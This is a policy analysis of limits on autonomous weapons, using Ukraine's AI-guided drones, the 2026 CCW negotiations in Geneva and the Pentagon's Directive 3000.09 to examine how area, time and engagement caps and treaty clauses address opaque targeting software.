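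A limit on area caps the number of civilians a weapon can encounter, provided the weapon can determine its position. Jamming in Ukraine disrupts satellite navigation, so some drones locate themselves by comparing camera images with stored satellite images, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Computer vision may therefore be used to keep the weapon inside its permitted area as well as to choose the target. In a trial described in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes.

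Time limits are harder to defeat by deception. They matter because civilians keep arriving and the commander's information gets old. If 60 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, a drone with a 2% error rate will meet 10 of them in ten minutes and wrongly flag 0.2 on average. In eight hours it will meet 480 and wrongly flag 9.6 on average. A longer flight also gives the drone more looks at each vehicle. If every look carried a separate 2% chance of error, ten looks would raise the chance of at least one wrong flag to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. In practice the network would often repeat its earlier answer, so the increase would be smaller.

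A limit on engagements caps the number of mistaken attacks, including those caused by a fault that nobody imagined. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which the ICRC cites, provides a precedent. It exempts a weapon from its ban if the weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of them detects and engages a single object, and the weapon meets other conditions. However, the number of attacks is a crude measure of harm, because the harm from one missile depends on whether it hits an empty van or a full bus.

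Deactivation limits how long a fault continues, but only if someone notices the fault and the signal gets through. Suppose the example drone makes 9.8 mistaken attacks in an hour, or about one every six minutes. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice the first mistake and stop the drone, it will make one or two more. At ten times that error rate, it will make about 16 more. Article 36 warns against treating deactivation as a solution in itself. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC would require a weapon to destroy or disable itself. A 1907 treaty similarly required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

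The rule on mission parameters protects the other limits. Without it, a drone that found no tanks before its deadline might extend its own search. Under the rule, the drone has to stop if it can't contact a person to approve more time. The rule doesn't help if the commander set the limits too wide.

### What holds when the error rate is unknown

The average number of wrong flags is the number of civilian vehicles the drone encounters multiplied by its error rate:

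- whole town: 490 × 0.02 = 9.8
- a tenth of the town: 49 × 0.02 = 0.98
- a tenth of the town, in conditions that raise the error rate to 20%: 49 × 0.20 = 9.8

In the last case, the commander has cut the search area by nine-tenths, and the expected number of mistakes has returned to its original level. The enemy can also change the conditions. Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones, according to Euromaidan Press. The stripes are meant to hide real targets, but if engineers then retrained their network on striped vehicles, it might start to flag striped delivery vans as targets.

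If the drone carries enough missiles to attack everything it flags, the limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Average mistaken attacks at a 2% error rate | At a 20% error rate | Most possible at any error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town, 490 civilian vehicles | 9.8 | 98 | 490 |
| A tenth of the town, 49 civilian vehicles | 1.0 | 9.8 | 49 |
| The same tenth, one engagement | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 1 |
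| Desert, no civilian vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure in the last column is the smaller of the number of civilian vehicles present and the number of engagements allowed. Neither number depends on the network, so a cap on engagements limits the harm even if the weapon is completely opaque. So does a rule against using the weapon where there are civilians, as long as the commander is right that there are none. Limits on area and time also set a ceiling, but here it is 49 destroyed civilian vehicles, which is hardly acceptable. A commander who expects only one mistake in that area is still relying on the 2% figure. Restrictions on target type depend entirely on the network's accuracy.

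A cap on engagements does not make the drone better at telling tanks from vans. In the town, about half of the vehicles it flags as targets are civilian. To hit as many armoured vehicles as one uncapped drone, the army would need about 19 single-shot drones, which together would attack the same number of civilian vehicles, about 9.8. The advantage of the cap is that the commander can check what each drone hit before launching the next. That advantage disappears if all 19 take off together, so the cap needs to cover the whole operation.

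### The proposed ban on targeting people

In August the ICRC asked the expert group to prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any others whose target profile represents people. The wording follows the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. Similarly, under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with soldiers inside, because the tank would trigger the attack.

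The ICRC argues partly that a person's legal status can depend on things no sensor records. Its October 2025 paper gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Attacking the thief may be lawful during the theft if the thief is helping the enemy, but it is unlawful if the motive is personal gain. Signs of surrender are also ambiguous. The United States and Canada interpret a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium interpret it as surrender. The ICRC adds that a large swarm unable to recognise surrendering or unconscious soldiers might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, even against combatants.

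Article 36 is also concerned about bias. A network trained on data shaped by racism or sexism may misidentify some groups more often than others, and the organisation doesn't think correcting the data is a strong enough response.

For now, the limits of the technology on Ukrainian drones support the ban. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had worked out how to tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. One reason is that most of the available footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras might show a uniform or a badge, but not why someone was carrying a rifle out of a base.

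The case for an exception is strongest on a front line that all civilians have left. A drone that attacked anyone who moved there would mostly hit enemy soldiers, and people sent to do the same job could be killed. But some of those moving would already be wounded or trying to surrender, and limiting the drone to one engagement would not make it lawful to attack them.

### Objects that are military by nature

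The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text included the same limit. Armies may lawfully attack other objects because of their location, purpose or use, such as a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Under the ICRC's proposal they still could, but a person would have to choose the particular hotel or bridge.

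Objects that are military by nature are less likely to become civilian after launch and are usually easier to recognise. In the ICRC's example, a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The law also presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is civilian, but when an autonomous weapon strikes, no person is there to doubt whether the target is military.

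The example drone already complies with this restriction because its intended targets are armoured vehicles, but it would still flag civilian vehicles by mistake. The restriction prevents a different mistake, in which the software correctly recognises a truck but the truck no longer carries soldiers.

The ICRC's restriction would be a considerable military disadvantage, because armies move much of their food, fuel and ammunition in ordinary vehicles. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reports that the model in one Ukrainian guidance system learned to recognise cars, trucks and motorcycles. Ukraine is also using AI-guided drones against Russian supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The restriction would prevent autonomous weapons from choosing ordinary supply trucks there as targets. However, these trucks are also the targets most easily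 confused with civilian traffic, so exempting them would remove much of the protection for civilians.

### Jamming and the drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is adding AI to its drones mainly because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. The usual remedy is last-mile targeting, in which the pilot picks an object on the screen and the drone follows it even if the link fails. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone whose software flies the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

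Such guidance raises the share of small drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine. These figures, which The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* takes from CSIS, are based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. They don't measure whether the pilot chose the target well. The ICRC's limits would not reduce this gain in accuracy, because the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely for locking on to a target that a person has selected.

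Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The newer "middle strike" drones may be an exception. The defence ministry said in June 2026 that an operator flies the drone to a designated target grid, where the onboard software searches for military equipment, marks a target and dives on it. The ministry does not mention a person confirming the target. If no one does, the drone is an autonomous weapon limited to a set area.

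That would be hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, as reported in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). It would also weaken one of the ICRC's arguments, made in the 2021 recommendation in *Autonomous weapons*, that its proposed limits are in line with current military practice. In October 2025, the ICRC still found that humans supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time.

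Jamming is a good objection to any rule that a person must always be able to intervene, since such a rule would ground drones when they are most useful. It does little to undermine the other limits, because a timer and a counter need no radio link and a commander can set a boundary before launch. The ICRC asks for supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible". Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that these drones would become more common, and described AI targeting as "raw, unfinished tech".

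Armed forces have their own reasons for caution. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend too much time over Russian cities. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, likewise thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

The limits fit air defence much better. A Russian Shahed attack drone is military by nature and has nobody on board, and an interceptor that rams it can do so only once. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer can spot such a target sooner than a person and be more agile. The limit on area is harder to apply because interceptors have to protect a vast country, but in airspace closed to civilian aircraft, a larger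 area adds little risk of hitting the wrong aircraft.

### Swarms and decoys

Russia has roughly three times Ukraine's manpower, so Ukrainian developers want each pilot to control many more drones. Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy could multiply the country's drone forces "by a factor of 100". Tight limits would reduce that gain, because a commander would have to assess many small areas and short missions instead of one large operation.

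The limits also have to apply to the swarm as a whole. A hundred drones with one attack each can make a hundred mistakes. If the commander allows only 20 attacks in total, the drones would have to keep a shared count, which jamming could prevent. A simpler method is to put explosives on 20 of them and use the other 80 as scouts.

Enemies can exploit a cap on attacks by setting out dummy tanks, since a drone that uses its only attack on a dummy achieves nothing. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its software can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface and heat. A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once anyway, so the cap doesn't restrict it further.

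Small Wars Journal describes a reported test near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this. If each drone carried one charge, the swarm could have made at most ten attacks, and its operators may also have limited the area and the time. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would still have forbidden the test. Drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which would make it hard for others to check whether they had stayed within their limits.

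## The treaty negotiations in Geneva

An army that limits where, when and how often its autonomous weapons attack can drop those limits as soon as they become inconvenient. A treaty would make that harder, and the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade. Their draft text of June 2026 required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In a few days of bargaining in early September, negotiators removed much of the draft's language on opacity.

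### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW consists of a short general treaty and five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it and binds only the states that accept it.

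The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no delegation formally objects. A government can let through a text it dislikes, but any one member can block it. If each member independently had a 99% chance of letting a clause pass, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Delegations trade concessions and dislike blocking a text alone, so the actual odds are usually better. Still, a clause's survival depends more on how strongly its firmest opponent objects than on how many states want it.

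The veto extends to procedure. When the expert group's final session opened on 31 August, Russia accepted the arrangements for non-governmental participants on the condition that those participants made no accusations against states, and its agreement would lapse if they did, according to the United Nations transcript. A recent annual meeting of all the members, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes. The members skipped the general debate and mostly settled administrative matters such as the dates for 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks.

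Campaigners have long complained that the consensus rule lets a few states decide for everyone. In *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, Varella (2024) thought the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful agreement. Two years later the group agreed on a report, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all let it pass. The main argument for consensus is that rules these countries accept are worth more than rules they ignore, but getting them to accept the rules means compromising on the wording.

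The United States and Russia wanted weaker wording in a paragraph of the 3 September draft that said states "must" have effective internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents. The United States preferred "need to", because it did not think the law already required such mechanisms. Russia proposed "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must", according to the United Nations transcript.

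A paragraph in an earlier draft had restricted the manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted it because he could not find a suitable verb. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Germany, Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. The text still banned the use of such weapons, but it no longer covered a state that builds them for export.

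### What changed between December and September

The group's 2023 mandate was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding, so its report is closer to a list of elements than to a draft treaty. The chair circulated new versions in December 2025 and June 2026, then revised the text again on 3 September, with one day left to reach consensus. The table tracks the clauses that matter most for opaque weapons.

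| Clause | December 2025 draft | June 2026 draft and later revisions | Report adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | None | All four in June; "explainable" gone by 3 September | Dropped, according to press reports |
| Effects that users can anticipate and limit | Ban on use if they cannot | Same ban | Dropped, according to press reports |
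| Limits on the number of engagements | Among the measures that states should take | A more general duty to be able to limit the weapon's effects | Dropped, according to press reports, though some measures of control remain |
| Review of modified systems | For changes with a "significant impact" | For "material" changes by 3 September | Absent, according to France |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission | Included | Included | Absent, according to France |

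The last two omissions are the easiest to confirm. In the week after the adoption, states met to prepare for the Review Conference, where CCW members assess the treaty about every five years. France listed both omissions among the missing elements, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States added that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modified systems. The clause on a weapon's mission must have been removed very late, because Türkiye still cited it on the afternoon of 4 September, hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript.

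There is only indirect confirmation that the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects was removed. On 3 September the draft's three prohibitions were paragraphs 31 to 33, and legal reviews were in paragraph 38. By the next afternoon Türkiye was referring to legal reviews as paragraph 37, so an earlier paragraph had been removed. The other paragraph numbers Türkiye cited are consistent with the removal of one of the three prohibitions. The evidence on engagements is weaker. France did not mention them, and the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still specifies how people exercise control.

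It is also hard to establish who insisted on the final cuts. The chair suspended Friday's meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and sent the member states to a smaller room for the evening. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists no recordings after that afternoon. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

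Some of the text that bears on opacity survived. According to the chair, the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report also affirms that humanitarian law applies and requires control and human judgement. Austria found the outcome well below its expectations, while the United States spoke of "tremendous accomplishments".

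### The clause on predictable and explainable weapons

The December draft asked states to make sure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits, but it did not require the weapon to be predictable or explainable. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers noticed this gap in January. The June draft filled it by requiring adequately predictable and reliable functions, which the ICRC in August called essential to making human control meaningful.

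Much of the discussion on 2 September was about how demanding the clause should be. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of its terms. In a revision the next morning, the chair added "adequately" before "reliable" and deleted "explainable". Britain had suggested keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable" instead. Chile, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss of "explainable".

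That afternoon the United States asked the group to delete the whole clause. It was willing to work with the concepts, but expected this to take "quite a bit more work", and the session had about a day left. It also wanted the paragraphs on reducing risk to state that their purpose was compliance with humanitarian law. Israel supported the deletion, arguing that nobody had made clear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law.

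Israel had a point about the wording. Nottingham University offered definitions that would have helped. For example, they separated reliability, the probability that a weapon functions correctly, from predictability, the ability to anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions. The example drone's reliability would be measured by its 2% rate of wrong flags in tests, and its predictability would depend on whether engineers could tell a commander what that rate would be in the next town. The definitions set no maximum error rate, but the law of war does not set a number for excessive civilian harm either.

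Ukraine defended the clause on practical grounds on 2 September, arguing that any responsible user of these weapons wants them to be reliable and predictable, so the text reflected "ordinary common sense", according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine relies heavily on drones and has more reason than most states to resist rules that would hamper them. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with the law, for instance when estimating collateral damage, if it could not predict what its weapon would do. Pakistan said it could not see how anyone could be held accountable without traceability.

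That afternoon, Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep the clause. Only the United States and Israel asked to delete it, while Türkiye wanted to qualify "predictable". The clause would probably have survived a vote, but the report needed consensus, so the clause's supporters had to decide whether keeping it was worth losing the report. Several had already said that they could accept a weaker text as a basis for later talks. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts "in some capacity" so that its successors could carry them forward.

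Utrecht University had argued that it would be better to write the substance of the four terms into other paragraphs than to list the terms in one, and that most of that substance was already there. In its view, the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects covered predictability, the paragraphs on testing and biased data covered reliability, and the requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected use and effects covered explainability. Traceability was the least well covered, so Utrecht proposed its sentence on keeping logs.

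This worked only in part. If the press reports are right, the group also dropped the ban that Utrecht relied on for predictability. France lists the technical characteristics of tests among the missing elements. But the requirement about understanding remained, so explainability may have kept more of its substance than the other three terms, even though the word was removed first.

### Unforeseeable effects and retrained software

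Delegations had already argued over whether the law requires an attacker to foresee a weapon's effects. On 3 September the United States repeated that the ban on unforeseeable effects overlapped with the paragraphs around it. Russia wanted to add a passage on civilian casualties, loss of control and terrorists acquiring the weapons, taken from the group's 2019 report. One delegation proposed rewriting the paragraph and another proposed extending it, so the chair set it aside for later.

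Dropping the ban does not make such weapons lawful. The December draft also banned weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully, and similar language remained in the 3 September draft. A government that accepts the argument about foresight can apply this more general rule to the example drone over a town. But a government that rejects the argument can now claim that states considered a foreseeability test and chose not to adopt it. Panama tried to prevent this by stating that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with existing duties, especially the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

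The clause on modified systems failed even though hardly anyone opposed the idea behind it. The United States said on 3 September that it could not accept the clause. Britain pointed out that the wording would have required lawyers to review whether the modification complied with the law, when they should ask whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully. Brazil then recalled that the United States had once suggested different wording, based on whether a change substantially affects the circumstances in which a state may lawfully use the weapon.

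That test would suit neural networks better than asking whether the change is "material". If engineers retrained the example drone, its error rate might fall over farmland but rise in towns. Its average accuracy might hardly change, but the lawyers would need to know that the places where a commander may lawfully use it had changed. The United States has named the review of modified systems as a subject for further work, so the clause is more likely to return than the one on predictability.

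### Paragraph 25 and networked weapons

After years of disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, the group settled on a working description. Paragraph 25 of the report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) describes one as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be able to find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by an operator. Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

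The chair recorded the group's understanding that the paragraph applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A system that can kill is therefore covered even when an army uses it only to destroy equipment. However, a weapon is not covered merely because it distributes its shots among a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. It is covered if people have set only a category of target and the system decides which objects in that category to attack. Harpy and the example drone would both be covered.

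If a crew chooses a column of tanks and fires a salvo of missiles at it, the missiles would apparently not be covered, even if each one picks its own tank. That makes sense if the column contains only tanks, but if civilian cars are driving among them, a neural network in the missile has to tell cars from tanks, as it does in the example drone, and its errors are equally hard to foresee.

Sari focuses on the words "operating together". Earlier versions required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon could not operate without it. In Sari's example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not part of the weapon. The chair thought the new words meant the same thing and would cause fewer misunderstandings. Sari doubts this, because components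 can operate together much more loosely than a launcher and its missile.

Modern armies increasingly connect sensors, software and weapons in networks. One drone might photograph a truck, a program on a distant server might label it, and the closest launcher might fire. A different drone, program and launcher might handle the next target. Sari concludes that the components that make up the autonomous weapon can change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to know them in advance.

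This makes opacity harder to manage. With 10 sensors, 4 programs and 6 launchers, a network can combine one of each in 240 ways. A program that labels vehicles accurately in one drone's video may do badly with another's, as the experiments with radar angles suggest, so testing one combination is little guide to how the others will perform. Sari adds that equipment that is not a weapon might need a weapons review under Article 36 only because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the delegations intended this.

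The emphasis on capability also affects decision-support systems. If software can find a target and send it to a launcher, and a person only has to confirm, the combined system might be capable of running without that person. Read literally, paragraph 25 could cover such a system even while someone approves every strike. Many governments would reject this reading because it would classify some of their existing targeting software as autonomous weapons. But it would close a loophole that lets an army call a system decision support and then remove the confirmation step when war breaks out.

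### The vote in New York and the new mandate

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The committee decides by majority, so opponents could not block the resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. Support has barely changed since 2023, when 164 states voted for the committee's first resolution on the subject. Most states have long agreed that something should be done about these weapons. The dispute is over whether to negotiate binding rules, which was a question for the Review Conference in November.

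Governments had set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript:

| State | What it wanted next |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, with the September report as the basis |
| South Africa | A clear mandate to negotiate, within the CCW |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments |
| France | Possibly a mandate to negotiate, but open to a compromise |
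| India | More time for discussion, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| United States | Several years of work, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions |
| Russia | A new mandate for the group as a forum for discussion |

Austria argued that another round of discussion would not solve what the group had failed to solve in its last week. Panama suggested that if states did want more talks without negotiating, five days a year would be enough. The United States answered that an instrument would require even more detailed legal and technical work than before. The unfinished clause on modified systems shows that this is partly true. But the United States had also asked the group to delete the clause on predictability rather than keep working on it, so more time alone would not bring agreement.

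Russia's opposition was more fundamental. It sees no convincing reason for new bans or restrictions, believes autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye had also said on 4 September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

The Review Conference reached agreement a day after its scheduled end on 20 November. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that states agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. The states did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

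Supporters of a treaty therefore got a much shorter timetable than the United States wanted, and a task that goes beyond discussion. Opponents can still prevent the text from becoming a binding protocol, because that decision requires consensus. The experts will resume work in 2027 from a report that lacks most of the clauses on opacity. Germany and Ireland said in September that missing subjects could return in later negotiations, but supporters of the clause on predictability would have to persuade the governments that objected to it before it could be restored.

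### A treaty outside the CCW

Panama pointed to a possible way around a deadlock. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its 128 members, at least 65, can call a conference to consider a new protocol. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, and 66 of them were CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But some of the 66 might hesitate to call a conference over American and Russian objections, and the conference itself would probably seek consensus, as the one that wrote the CCW did in 1980.

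Governments have twice negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW. In May 1996 its members tightened its rules on landmines but did not prohibit anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to separate talks that October, and 122 of them signed a ban in December 1997. In 2006, a CCW Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway began separate talks a few months later, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008.

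Negotiators concluded both treaties quickly and kept them strict because the states that opposed a ban could not veto it. Those states also stayed out of both treaties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could restore every clause in the table above, but the two governments that asked to delete the clause on predictability would probably not sign it.

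A ban can influence countries that never join. More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, and most have stopped. Banks, manufacturers and allies may avoid a weapon that much of the world has outlawed. But this pressure weakens when a country feels threatened. After Russia used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine ban. They did not want to give up a weapon that their most likely enemy was using, and they might reason the same way about autonomous drones.

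Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them. But a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. This is a problem for any treaty, but a bigger one if the countries with the most advanced software don't join. In September, Russia, India and South Africa warned against moving the subject out of the CCW or creating parallel sets of rules. South Africa's warning is especially significant because the country wants a treaty, whereas Russia can block one in the CCW.

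The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 offers a third model. Negotiators worked by consensus until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. If the experts in Geneva produce a good text by 2028 and one or two states veto it, supporters could take that text to the General Assembly too. The major military powers would have helped write the rules, and some might join later, as China did with the arms trade treaty in 2020.

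The risk is that governments that expect to be outvoted in New York will have less reason to compromise in Geneva. Supporters would also have to choose between accepting the consensus text, which would probably say little about predictability, and adding the missing clauses on opacity. If they added them, they could no longer argue that every major power had already accepted the wording.

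## National directives and voluntary commitments

While the talks in Geneva continue, armed forces buy and use autonomous weapons under their own governments' rules. The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It sets standards for design and testing, and requires approval from senior officials for some weapons. It does not ban any particular weapon, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the new version came out.

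### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select targets itself. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The example drone is autonomous because its operator chooses only a class of vehicle.

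Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless they fall under an exemption. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and fire only at objects
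- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, for example by jamming them

The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption. The example drone fits none of them.

The word "intended" in the first exemption can be interpreted broadly. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If the example drone had a setting that made it wait for an operator to pick each target, and the army ordered crews to leave it on, the army could class the drone as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Commanders would need approval before changing the setting, but an outsider looking at the drone could not tell whether they had obtained it. The working description that the expert group adopted in September 2026 avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do.

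The directive applies only to weapons, which arguably leaves out Maven, since it proposes targets but carries no explosives. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

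### What the officials must verify

If the US Army wanted the example drone, three officials would have to approve it before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before the army could use it in operations.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
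| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that crews can exercise it |
| Limits and monitoring | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or checks with its operator | A monitoring scheme can detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Results of those tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
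| Understanding | Plans to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Controls that trained operators readily understand, and training on the weapon's limits |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Controls can be easy to understand even if the network behind them is not. A screen that showed whether the drone was searching, which vehicle it was about to attack and how to stop it would probably meet the requirement, even though the crew wouldn't know that the network responds to ladders.

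Another clause goes further and calls for technology and data that are open to audit and "explainable by relevant personnel". But the word "appropriate" qualifies this requirement, and neither list of what officials must verify includes explainability. It enters the review only indirectly, through AI principles that require an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. Officials satisfied with the drone's test results and training data records could probably approve it even if no one had found the misleading cue.

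The directive also sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials would have to decide whether wrongly flagging 2% of civilian vehicles was acceptable.

After engineers retrain the drone, it needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Adding pictures of tractors to the training data might not require new approval. Smaller changes still require tests to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded", but the Pentagon's shrunken testing office directs much of that work.

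### Waivers and an unused review

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

The waiver covers only the approvals. The duties to test a weapon and review its legality also appear in other parts of the directive and would remain, but senior officials outside the programme would no longer have to agree that the tests were good enough. This matters a great deal with an opaque weapon, because its developers may not have thought to test it in some situations, such as around builders' vans.

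For at least a decade, the review seems to have gone unused. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, confirmed before the 2023 revision that the full process had still never been triggered. Later that year the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (2023). The 2026 defence act now requires it to report waivers to congressional committees, with its reasons and how long it expects them to last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

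A review can influence what an army builds even if no weapon goes through it. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons and may have avoided proposing weapons that would need it. The 2023 revision was partly an attempt to correct that impression. Horowitz also credited the policy with committing the military to human judgement. But the public record contains no example of officials rejecting a weapon, or sending it back for more tests, because nobody could explain how it chose its targets.

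### The 2026 rewrite and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about adopting AI faster and did not suspend the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so a newer version may have changed parts of the 2023 procedure.

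The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 2012 and 2023 versions could each stand for up to ten years, a long time for rules about software that engineers retrain every few weeks. But an annual review also gives the Pentagon a regular chance to loosen rules that have become inconvenient. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego 2026).

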